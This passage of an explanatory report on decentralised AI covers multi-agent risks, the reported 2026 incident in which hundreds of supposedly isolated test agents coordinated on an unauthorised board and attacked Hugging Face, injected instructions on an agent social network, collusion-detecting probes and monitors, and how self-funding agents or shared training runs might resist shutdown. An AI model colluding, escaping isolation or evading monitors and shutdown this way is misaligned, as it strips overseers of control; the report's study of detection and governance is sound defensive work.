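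Shared resources can run out for a similar reason. Imagine a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, where the stock left after each season's catch doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each every season, because the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 40 and recovers only to 80. The next catch leaves 20, which grows to 40, and the agents exhaust the lake in the third season. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) tested language-model agents in games of this kind. Only the most capable models preserved the resource, and even they often failed.

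Many agents may also fail together because they use the same model. Suppose 1,000 agents depend on a model that is unavailable on 1% of days. On those days, all 1,000 stop at once. If they were divided equally among ten models, each also unavailable on 1% of days but failing independently, an average of 10 agents would still be out of action per day, but the chance of all 1,000 stopping on the same day would be negligible. Ordinary software has already failed this way on a large scale. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

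Using more varied models reduces this risk but can make coordination harder. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents built on the same model may predict one another more easily, and their two driving models failed because they had learned different habits.

### The Hugging Face attack and open agent platforms

The largest known case of unplanned coordination among agents in 2026 involved only one owner. In July, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking abilities when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were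 mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public, that its own agents had probably carried it out. The incident shows that agents meant to be isolated may not stay isolated, and that hundreds of them can work together without anyone having planned it. It is weaker evidence about agents with different owners, which wouldn't usually share a task as these did. But once OpenAI knew what had happened, it could act against all the agents at once, which nobody could do in a network with hundreds of owners.

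Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026, brought together agents with different owners. It claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). Papadopoulos and colleagues put the number that interacted there at its peak in the tens of thousands. According to a risk assessment cited in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 506 posts containing instructions aimed at AI readers appeared within 72 hours. Strangers were clearly trying to redirect other people's agents, but the number of posts doesn't show how many agents obeyed the instructions or whether any passed them on.

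*ASTELD* (2026) cites a report that a campaign called ClawHavoc placed 1,184 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace. If the report is accurate, attackers were already using the route that worked best in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The number again counts only attempts, and people could have installed these add-ons without any agent recommending them to another.

Self-copying instructions have also appeared without a researcher designing them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites OpenAI's September 2026 account of instructions that copied themselves into emails, files and workplace messages while the company was training its models to withstand attacks. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. None of these accounts describes a jailbreak that spread by itself among agents with different owners outside a test. However, an early outbreak could be hard to recognise if each owner saw only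 their own agent's activity.

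## Who can watch a network of agents that nobody owns?

Each owner in an agent network can read only its own agents' records. Suppose a stranger asks three companies' assistants one question each, and the answers together reveal where an executive will be on a certain day. Each company's log shows only one polite exchange, so someone would have to compare all three to notice the pattern.

The companies have reasons not to compare them. Logs contain customers' messages, prices and business plans, and the other owners may be competitors. Nobody can order them to cooperate either, whereas OpenAI had authority over every agent that attacked Hugging Face. In its 2025 call for visiting researchers, the Institute for Decentralized AI argued that independent owners have very little incentive to hand oversight to a central controller. It offered five posts, each with its own research question:

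- how to establish who an agent is and who answers for it;
- what statistics can say about unusual behaviour in groups of agents;
- how to detect such behaviour while the agents are running;
- what anyone can prove about the safety of a network;
- how agents can build up trust and audit one another.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), by Marro, Chan and colleagues, carries the institute's name and covers the rules websites set for agents. It is unclear whether the institute's AI Safety Fund project or its visitors have published results on detection. Other groups, some with overlapping members, have published such results.

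### Proving who an agent is

An airline that receives a booking from an agent needs to know who sent it and who will answer for a mistake. Digital signatures can establish this. A person keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. A credential is a signed statement about a key, such as a bank's confirmation that a key belongs to Ana.

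Ana can delegate by signing a statement that the agent with key K may spend up to €500 on flights until Friday. The agent signs its booking with K and attaches her statement, and the airline checks both signatures, the price and the date. If the agent hires a second agent to compare fares, it signs a further statement with narrower limits, such as no permission to pay. The chain of statements leads back to Ana, so she can't later deny that she authorised the agent, though she may dispute whether it did what she meant.

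These signatures show that Ana gave permission, but not that the agent is behaving well, since an agent with an infectious jailbreak still holds valid keys. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that delegation between agents can contain a vulnerability or amplify it. In Ana's case, the €500 limit contains it.

Current standards cover parts of this. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) argues that the main agent protocols handle communication but not trust, and describes ERC-8004, a standard meant to add trust through a blockchain.

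| Standard | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (Anthropic) | A common way for agents to find and use tools | Whether the agent or the tool is trustworthy |
| Agent2Agent (Google) | Messages and task tracking between agents, with a "card" describing each one | Whether an agent does what its card promises |
| OAuth 2.0 | Limited access to an account without the password | Websites must run servers to manage permissions, which is a burden for small ones |
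| Decentralized Identifiers (W3C) | An identity that its holder controls | How the holder has behaved |
| Web certificates | Proof that a server controls a web address | How the server's owner behaves |
| ERC-8004 | Shared records of agents' reputations, with stronger checks for valuable tasks | Whether the clients who leave ratings are genuine |
| agent-permissions.json | A website's rules for visiting agents | Whether agents obey |

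The last of these is the proposal by Marro and colleagues. A website publishes a short file of rules, such as "agents may post at most ten times an hour" or "ask a human before following a link". Compliance is voluntary, as it is with robots.txt, the file websites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. The large search engines generally respect it, but programs that harvest data often ignore it. A written rule still makes monitoring easier, because an eleventh post within an hour is a clear breach even if its text looks ordinary.

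Governments are at an earlier stage. The US standards agency NIST was still asking which controls work in its request for information on "Securing AI Agent Systems". The blockchain company Consensys replied in March 2026, according to its *AI agents are handling real money* (2026).

None of these standards stops one person from creating identities in bulk, since new keys cost almost nothing. If each agent is limited to ten posts an hour, an owner with 1,000 identities could still post 10,000 times an hour. Bulk creation can also make the number of registered accounts misleading, as seems to have happened on Moltbook.

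Approval or a deposit can limit such Sybil attacks, but someone trusted has to grant the approval. *Decentralized Multi-Agent System with Trust-Aware Communication* (2025) warns that a central registry is a single point of failure and can censor its users. The paper proposes letting participants control their own identities instead, which removes the gatekeeper but doesn't by itself limit how many identities each person has.

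### Finding anomalies in a graph of agents

A detector can treat a network as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line between any two that exchange messages. It records features of each agent, such as how often it writes and about what. A graph neural network then combines each agent's features with those of its neighbours, so it may treat a request to a payroll assistant for bank details as normal from a usual contact but odd from a stranger. Some detectors learn to reconstruct normal graphs from a compressed description and flag the agents they reconstruct badly. Others learn from labelled examples of attacks or errors. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) lists a method called GUARDIAN, which takes a graph of agents and returns the position of the anomaly.

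Looking at several agents together can reveal what no single agent shows. Suppose a detector measures how unusual each agent is in standard deviations and flags scores above 3. Three conspirators who each score 2 escape. If honest agents' scores vary independently, the combined score of the three is

(2 + 2 + 2) / √3 ≈ 3.5,

which is above the limit. However, a monitor that doesn't know who is conspiring has to search for the group. Twenty agents form 2²⁰ − 21 = 1,048,555 groups of two or more, and some will look suspicious by chance, so the limit has to rise. The graph helps by narrowing the search to agents that have been in contact.

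*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on teams of agents that solved puzzles modelled on escape rooms. Each puzzle consisted of small tasks with known answers, so a program could label every mistake. The test data contained 17,180 actions, about 20% of them faulty. The table gives the best results as AUROC (AUC), on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

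| What the detector learned from | Best method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Gemma language models acting as judges | 0.54–0.60 |
| Correct actions only | DOMINANT, a graph method | 0.70 |
| 5% of faulty actions labelled | DeepSAD and G-Safeguard | 0.80 |
| All training actions labelled | XGBoost | 0.88 |

With full labels, XGBoost, a general-purpose method that works on tables of features, beat G-Safeguard, which uses a graph to model how agents interact. G-Safeguard scored 0.83, and another graph method, TAM, scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Using a graph therefore doesn't guarantee better detection, and labels mattered more than the choice of method. Labels are also the data a network of separate owners is least likely to have, since someone would need to read the logs to produce them.

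When one mistake led to others, detectors tended to catch the later ones and miss the first. Errors in long-range planning were the hardest to find, with an average AUROC of 0.51. The language-model judges cost roughly 100 times as much to run as conventional detectors. The tests used cooperative teams with complete records and unintentional faults, so an attacker who tries to look normal should be harder to catch.

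### Why most alarms would be false

Serious attacks are probably far rarer than the faults in these tests. Suppose 10 of a million interactions are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious interactions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises

0.99 × 10 ≈ 10 true alarms

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false alarms,

so only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. At five minutes each, checking them all would take more than 830 hours. If 20% of interactions were malicious, as many as were faulty in the tests by Ma and colleagues, 96% of the same detector's alarms would be genuine. To make even half of the alarms genuine in the first case, the detector would have to flag only 0.001% of harmless interactions, a thousandth of the original rate.

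If the checks make independent mistakes, a second check with the same accuracy would reduce 10,000 false alarms to 100, and a third would leave one, while nearly all the true alarms would remain. Screening everything with a cheap detector and using a language model to examine only what the detector flags could also save money. But checks can share the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites Guneet Kohli's research on correlated errors in panels of AI judges, titled "Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes". If three judges all mistake the same unusual but harmless request for an attack, the second and third do not remove the false alarm.

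### Detecting secret collusion from inside the models

Colluding agents may write nothing suspicious, so Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these numbers, on committees of four agents in which two secretly steered the vote. The probe scores each agent, and the monitor has to combine the four scores.

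A monitor could take the highest score, or subtract the average of the lower two from the average of the upper two. With scores of 2.5, 2.3, 0.2 and 0, the second method gives 2.4 − 0.1 = 2.3. The best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each one shows it, neither of which is known in advance. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in all cases, and none of their methods performed best on every task.

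They then applied the probes to blackjack games in which one agent used ordinary table talk to signal the card count to another. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four models. Claude Sonnet, which read only the transcripts and had seen examples from the committees, caught 11 of 20 colluding games. The probes were less reliable on collusion that emerged without instructions.

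Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, argue that collusion probes mostly detect that an agent was told to collude, not that it decided to obey. They ran 2,500 committee discussions and included agents that received the instruction but refused. A probe trained by the method of Rose and colleagues did not distinguish these agents from real colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe also trained on refusals separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input.

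The decision to collude seems to leave some trace. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let them choose, and trained a probe on their choices. The probe still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after they removed the instruction. A version used as a monitor with the instructions in place had an AUROC of 0.91, but it caught only 45% of collusion attempts when false alarms were limited to 1% of honest discussions. Monitoring the conversation worked less well. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the secret goal before the vote, and even a program given every agent's public position caught just 5%.

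These methods also assume a single monitor with access to the activations of every agent. Owners who use a commercial model through the internet can't see its activations. Those who run their own models could apply the probe and publish only its scores, but a dishonest owner could report a false low score.

### Raising an alarm in time

A monitor that tests a conversation only after it ends may be too late to prevent harm, but one that tests after every message has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, an honest group has a 63% chance of triggering at least one in 100 messages.

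Rose and colleagues describe a solution that works like a bet. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it in each round *t* by a number E_t that reflects the new evidence:

W_t = W_(t−1) × E_t.

Evidence of collusion makes E_t greater than 1, but E_t must average no more than 1 when the agents are honest. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches 1/α. By a 1939 theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that an honest group ever triggers an alarm is at most α, however long the monitor watches. With α = 1%, the alarm threshold is 100. If W doubled every round, the alarm would come in the seventh round, when W reaches 128. Colluders who acted in the third round would escape, because W would be only 8.

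The 1% limit on false alarms applies to each group separately, so a monitor watching a million honest groups could still raise up to 10,000 of them. The guarantee also depends on knowing what honest behaviour looks like. Mohsin and Rahman used honest discussions to set the threshold of their live alarm, though by a different method, and found that its promised false-alarm rate no longer held when the agents' prompts used unfamiliar wording. They fixed this by calibrating on discussions whose wording was new to the probe. Owners in an open network write their own prompts and change them without telling anyone, so a monitor there would need to be recalibrated often.

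The live alarm caught 93% of attempts in the round when the instruction arrived, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Again, it did so mostly by detecting the instruction.

People outside a company sometimes discover what its agents have been doing. In September 2026 a group called the Nightingale Collective reported a message board used by OpenAI's agents. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) tried to analyse that account statistically, and every unexplained zero in the analysis turned out to come from a software bug. A monitor that reports nothing may also be broken, so anyone who relies on one should test it regularly with planted incidents.

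### What anyone can guarantee

A formal guarantee for an agent network would specify who the attackers are, what they can do, and how likely they are to cause harm. It might state that if fewer than a tenth of agents are hostile, the chance of a private record leaving the network is below one in a million. The institute's call allows for "statistical relaxations", meaning limits on probability in place of absolute proof. Ville's theorem provides such a limit, but for the probability of false alarms rather than of harm.

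Zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow for large models, and Schroeder de Witt wrote in 2025 that smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) didn't yet scale to the most advanced models either. The behaviour of simple software around the model is easier to guarantee. A payment program can enforce Ana's €500 limit whatever the agent tries to do.

Such limits can fail when information passes between agents. An agent barred from sending out customer records could give them to a second agent as a "summary", and the second agent could then send them out. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) compared a guard that checks each action locally with one that also tracks provenance, meaning where information and permissions came from. In 5,280 simulated episodes, the local guard let through 22 such failures that provenance tracking prevented. Agents with the provenance-tracking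 guard committed no violations, and neither did agents whose only safeguard was written rules in their prompts.

Zero violations in a test falls far short of a guarantee. Even if all 5,280 episodes had used the provenance guard, which they didn't, a true rate of one violation in 1,760 episodes would still produce a clean result about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million interactions would include about 570 violations. A real attacker would also look for cases that the test left out. Provenance tracking across companies has a further weakness, because one careless or dishonest owner can defeat it by removing the labels from the data.

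### Reputation and mutual audits

If agents can't prove that they are safe, others can at least consider how they have behaved. A simple reputation score is

(good ratings + 1) / (all ratings + 2).

An honest agent with 98 good ratings out of 100 scores 97%. An attacker can score 99.9% by creating 1,000 false clients that each leave a good rating. One remedy is to weight ratings by how the raters connect to agents that whoever is reading the ratings already trusts. If the 1,000 false clients have only two such connections, and each connection can carry one vote, they get two votes in total. This works until the attacker earns more connections by doing small jobs honestly, perhaps to prepare for cheating on a large one.

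ERC-8004 uses client ratings for low-value tasks and stronger evidence for valuable ones, such as having someone with a deposit at risk repeat the work. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes, however, that decentralisation alone does not strengthen agents' defences and has mostly been used to manage payments between them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes LOKA, a proposed protocol that settles disputes between agents by consensus voting, but false identities could sway the vote.

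Other projects ask auditors to examine the work itself. *TRUST* (2025) proposes a network of auditors who each check parts of a model's reasoning and have a financial incentive to be accurate. A later version, *TRUST* (2026), reports that this raised the reliability of open models from 45% to 72.4% by filtering out correct answers with faulty reasoning. This result concerns mistakes, not hostile agents. The later version also suggests having auditors approve sensitive actions before an agent takes them. This could prevent harm instead of only recording it, but it would slow the agent down and show outsiders some of what its owner wanted to keep private.

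Auditors can be dishonest too. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers auditors who jointly test whether a language model treats two groups of people equally. Each auditor has private test questions and shares only summary results with its neighbours, and some secretly work to make an unfair model look fair. Suppose three honest auditors each measure a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups, while a fourth reports zero. If all four report to one another and the honest ones repeatedly average the results, their estimate falls to 15, then 11.25, and after ten rounds to about 1, because the fourth reports zero every time.

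Taking the median of the four reports would keep the estimate at 20. But if only one auditor's questions reveal the unfair treatment, the median discards that honest finding, as robust aggregation discards unusual but honest updates in shared training. The paper assumes that auditors need approval to join, which at least prevents a platform from enrolling many fake auditors.

### Sharing signals without sharing logs

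Yu listed "global, federated anomaly detection" among the institute's research topics when announcing its launch. In federated detection, owners keep their logs to themselves and share only signals from them, such as counts of suspicious messages, fingerprints of known attacks or updates to a common detector. Exact fingerprints work poorly when agents reword an attack as they pass it on, but counts can still reveal it.

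Suppose 1,000 owners each see an average of one odd message a day, with random variation of about one. An attack raises the average to 1.2, a difference no single owner could notice. Across all owners, the expected total rises from 1,000 to 1,200, while its normal variation is only √1,000 ≈ 32. The increase is more than six times the normal variation, so the group can detect it within a day. Secure aggregation would let them compute the total without revealing anyone's count. The calculation assumes that the owners' counts vary independently, so a popular new app that caused odd messages for everyone on the same day would look just like an attack.

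Any owner can distort the result by reporting a false number. One defence is to cap each report, say at 10, and raise an alarm only when the total exceeds 1,160, which is five times the normal variation above average. If 20 dishonest owners report zero to hide the attack, the expected total falls only from 1,200 to 1,176, so the alarm probably still sounds. Faking an attack is easier. If the same 20 owners each report 10 on a quiet day, they raise the expected total to 1,180, which is above the threshold, and secure aggregation would hide which owners had done it.

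Two per cent of the owners could therefore trigger an alarm at will. If the network automatically blocked any agent accused in the reports, those owners could use this to shut out a competitor. If people investigated each alarm first, they would need to see the logs that the owners had declined to share.

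## Can a decentralised AI system be regulated or shut down?

A government could order owners to hand over their agents' logs or order a shared training run to stop, but it needs someone to give the order to. The largest shared training runs so far still depend on a few companies that choose the updates, store the files and maintain the software. However, nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public.

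### Why regulators count computing power

Many proposals for governing AI focus on compute because it is physical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes three properties that make compute easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable, because a large training run needs a site that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can stop a company from buying advanced chips. It is also quantifiable, because anyone with the right records can count the operations. Very few companies make the most advanced chips. In 2023 TSMC dominated production, and its only competitors were Samsung and Intel.

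The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs and cloud companies to report very large clusters, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The UK relies on developers to voluntarily submit their models for testing. Ansari notes that all three approaches depend on figures that developers report themselves.

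The American order assumed that serious training happens in one place. It applied to clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Covenant-72B's participants had upload connections about 900 times slower than the order's connection threshold, and their combined machines had well under a hundredth of its threshold for computing speed.

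### Linked data centres and community training

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two developments that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one company links several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, a community supplies the machines and no central organisation coordinates them. By this strict definition, no project was fully decentralised when they wrote, although some aimed to be.

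Distributed training makes little difference to regulators. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz called fears about it overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, however many sites they use. Each site would still be too big to hide, and connecting the sites would require conspicuous construction.

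Community training weakens all three properties that Ansari describes. A machine with eight processors uses too little electricity to attract attention. Export controls limit who can buy the best chips, but more than half of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B used gaming cards. And when participants rent from different cloud companies, each company sees only part of the training run.

Kryś and colleagues warn that developers could exploit this last gap through "compute structuring", dividing a run among several companies so that no part is large enough to report. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Cloud companies could detect it more easily if they shared information, but Kryś and colleagues think work on such monitoring is moving too slowly.

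An open training run is hard to keep secret because it has to recruit strangers. Covenant-72B's organisers made the storage location of every update visible to the whole network. A regulator could easily have found the run, but might have struggled to exercise authority over participants in many countries. A group that admitted only people it knew could be much harder to find, but it would have fewer machines.

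### How Covenant-72B compares with the EU's thresholds

Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, about 1/21 of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Covenant-72B took almost five times that many. Psyche Consilience also exceeded the threshold, while INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B fell below it.

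Decentralised training runs may soon reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations. If the largest runs kept growing 20-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated they had since 2020, one would pass the threshold in about spring 2027, or in early 2028 at fivefold growth. The slower estimate seems more plausible because no run larger than Covenant-72B appeared in the six months after it, but even that estimate assumes someone will pay for the machines. A community run could therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules for models years before it caught up with the frontier.

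Both thresholds are flexible. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It must also adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when changes in technology require it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10²⁶, which would be about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

### Who is responsible for a shared model

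The AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, which is the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a consortium has a model developed by different people or organisations, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself. A website that only hosts the model's files is not the provider.

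Covenant AI is the most likely provider of Covenant-72B, because its staff led the project and the model carries its name. The participants who supplied processors look more like contractors than providers. Releasing the weights free of charge doesn't by itself avoid the rules, because the Act covers free models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. These are only inferences from the guidelines, which are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

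Covenant AI's duties would probably be light. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU if they publish the weights and don't charge for the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Lidin and colleagues released Covenant-72B under the permissive Apache licence and named the public collection of web text that supplied most of its training data. It is less clear how the Commission would treat a project that gives its model away but pays participants in a tradable token.

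If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the open-source exemption no longer applies, and the provider has to assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft. A company can provide that protection in its own data centre. In a data-parallel run, every participant has a full copy of the model, so the coordinator would have to secure dozens of server rooms that belong to strangers.

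Responsibility also becomes harder to trace after release. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Covenant-72B, that would be about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Turning it into a chat model took 14.8 billion tokens, or

6 × 72 billion × 14.8 billion ≈ 6.4 × 10²¹ operations,

which is only 1.3% of the original compute. A stranger could make an equally large change, for example to remove the model's safety training, without taking on a provider's duties.

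The guidelines would be hardest to apply to a project with no coordinator. Suppose anonymous programmers publish a protocol, token holders vote on the training data, and the finished weights appear on several websites. The group might count as the provider, but it would have no postal address and no bank account from which to pay a fine. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start using fines to enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

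### Stopping a training run

A company that trains a model in its own data centre can switch off the machines, but no single party can halt a collectively trained model. Long (2024), who works at Pluralis, named this the "No-Off Problem" in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*.

The Covenant-72B run would not have been very hard to shut down, because it depended on a validator, Cloudflare's storage and payments through Bittensor, and losing any one of them could have ended it. Pluralis had even more control over Pluralis-8B.

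Bittensor had already had an emergency stop in July 2024, before the run, when thieves were emptying users' digital wallets. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*, the foundation behind the network put its validators behind a firewall and halted all transactions 35 minutes after the thefts began. It traced the attack to a malicious version of a software package that users had downloaded from a public library. The people who maintain and distribute a network's code can therefore repair it quickly, but an attacker who gains access to the same distribution channel can reach everyone who downloads the code.

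How much control individuals now have over Bittensor is disputed. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that three people jointly hold the keys needed to upgrade the network. Sam Dare of Covenant AI claimed that co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controls all three. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves denied that he could suspend payments to a project. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's projects, which changed their payments just as any other investor's sale would. He didn't respond to the claim about the upgrade keys. Even by his account, a large investor can reduce what participants earn.

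Stopping the organisers might not end a data-parallel run permanently. Each participant has a recent copy of the model, and Covenant AI also published copies from intermediate stages of training. Another group could resume from one of these copies with a new validator and different storage, if it could find enough machines. Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about peer-to-peer networks, in which participants' machines coordinate directly and replace any that fail. If such a network worked at scale, a regulator would have to stop most of the participants one by one.

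### Withdrawing or repairing a released model

If someone discovers a backdoor in a public model, the developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, and websites can delete the old files. This reduces new downloads but, as Ansari notes, nobody can recall or patch the copies that people already have. Any company that publishes weights has this problem, however it trained the model.

Repairs depend on the people who run the copies. If a fix reached 90% of the roughly 175,000 open machines that SentinelLABS found, about 17,500 would still have the flaw. Cloud companies and internet providers can disconnect machines whose owners ignore a warning, but cutting off a household's internet access over one flawed program would be drastic.

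Kryś and colleagues point out that even when a model's weights are public, serving many users still takes specialised hardware that few people can afford. Authorities can therefore act against the data centres that run a dangerous model for thousands of customers, though they would have much less success against one person running it at home.

Pluralis's design, in which no participant can assemble the full weights, changes the problem. There are no complete copies to track down, so the model disappears if every copy of any one stage is lost. But this is hard to bring about from outside. Suppose a model has 16 stages with eight copies of each, and half of the machines, chosen at random, go offline. The chance that at least one stage loses all its copies is

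1 − (1 − 0.5⁸)¹⁶ ≈ 6%.

If 90% of the machines go offline, the network will almost certainly lose a stage. A public model is even harder to eliminate, because it survives as long as one copy does. To repair Pluralis's type of model, the participants who hold the affected stage, or whoever controls the protocol, would have to cooperate.

### Stopping an agent that pays for itself

An agent could in principle keep itself running without its owner. It would need a digital wallet that it controls, work that people pay for, and a company that rents it a machine. It is unclear whether any agent has yet supported itself for long without human help.

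Such an agent would still depend on businesses that could stop it. If it uses a commercial model, the company that runs the model can close the account. The company that rents out the machine can switch it off. If the agent earns cryptocurrency but has to pay its bills in ordinary money, an exchange can refuse to convert it. An agent that runs a public model and pays its host directly in cryptocurrency avoids the first and last of these, but the host can still switch off the machine.

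Cutting off an agent's income could take a long time to work. The SENTINEL paper gives a price of $1.21 an hour, or about $29 a day, for a machine with a graphics processor. An agent with savings of $10,000 could rent one for more than 11 months. Switching off the machine is much faster, unless the agent has already copied itself to another machine it rented elsewhere.

The person who launched the agent may no longer control it. If the secret key to the agent's wallet exists only inside a sealed processor, even that person can't take the money back. The operator of the machine running the agent can still disconnect the machine, but may not know what the program does. For legal purposes, the best starting point is probably a signed record of who launched the agent and who agreed to answer for it, but someone planning to abandon an agent has no reason to create one.

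### How large the gap in governance is

The case for concern is that decentralised training undermines the method of regulation governments have relied on most. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents decentralised training as a direct attack on the compute bottleneck. If developers can divide training into pieces that fit on consumer machines, networks of small participants could produce capable models without large data centres. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects limit which models this kind of regulation can affect. If a government restricted a model that a volunteer network could reproduce, the restriction would mainly bind companies that obey the law.

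Better training methods add to the concern, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Even if community projects never catch up with the frontier, they could eventually train a model as capable as those that worry regulators today. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 15.7 million H100 equivalents, and the largest data centre holds less than 2% of it. Some of the rest is idle at any given time, though Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects could gather much of it.

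The opposing view is that the gap remains small. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any useful technique a community project invents and can afford better hardware. Fast memory alone accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Low-communication training lets people use scattered processors but doesn't reduce the number they need, so export controls still matter. However, Transformer's article cautions that reinforcement learning requires less communication between sites and could move more of the important training out of large facilities.

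For now, the figures support the second view for frontier models. They are less reassuring about smaller models, which can also be dangerous if they are good at a harmful task. Ansari cites research showing that models far below the compute thresholds can pose significant safety risks, and that thresholds low enough to cover them would disrupt many ordinary academic and business projects.

Resistance to shutdown also has benefits. A network with many independent operators can survive a bankruptcy, a power cut or a government's attempt to silence a lawful service. Long argues that openness, shared governance and wider access make decentralised AI less risky overall than AI run by a few companies. However, a network designed to resist censorship will tend to resist a justified emergency stop too, because it can't distinguish between them.

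Sharing the power to stop a system could reduce this conflict. If a shutdown needed approval from any five of nine independent key holders, four corrupt holders couldn't force one, and five could still approve one if the other four were unreachable. Ansari describes a similar proposal for AI chips, in which certain training runs would need approval from a majority of a group of governments. Nobody has yet put a detailed design into practice.

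### What governments could do

Ansari assessed 20 methods of governing AI through hardware and found that the easiest to introduce mostly involve monitoring cloud companies and controlling sales. The table covers the methods most relevant to community training.

| Option | Readiness, according to Ansari | Limits for community training |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Available now | Leave out privately owned machines and don't combine use across companies |
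| Export controls on chips | Available now | Don't restrict chips that people already own |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near term | Each company knows only its own customers |
| A register of advanced chips | Near term | Would have to include gaming cards to cover runs like Pluralis-8B |
| Counters on chips that record operations | Needs research | Older chips would have no secure counter |
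| Switching off chips remotely | Needs research | Countries that import chips are likely to object |

When a data centre's operator cooperates, software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from the centre's power use and network traffic. Accuracy falls when several companies host parts of the same training run, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work.

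Kryś and colleagues recommend better methods for detecting compute structuring and a proper estimate of how much computing power communities could pool. They also suggest that governments setting export controls take into account a chip's memory speed and the connections between processors inside a machine, which matter even when the machines are far apart. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and society develops adequate defences.

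Closer monitoring also carries risks. Usage records can reveal trade secrets and private research, and an oppressive government could use a chip register to find its critics' machines. Remote switches would give the countries that produce chips, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computers. Ansari expects that rules based on training compute will eventually need to be supplemented with tests of what models can do. These tests would work equally well on a model that strangers trained together, provided someone is responsible for submitting it.

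On-chip counters may also arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years. If work began in late 2026, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034. Community training would have caught up with the frontier by then if the growth rates that Epoch AI measured held.

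## Why do some researchers call this a priority, and do their arguments hold?

Governments may struggle to control decentralised AI, yet the Institute for Decentralized AI wants more of it. At its launch in September 2025, the institute outlined two arguments for research on the security of such systems. Its power-concentration argument runs as follows:

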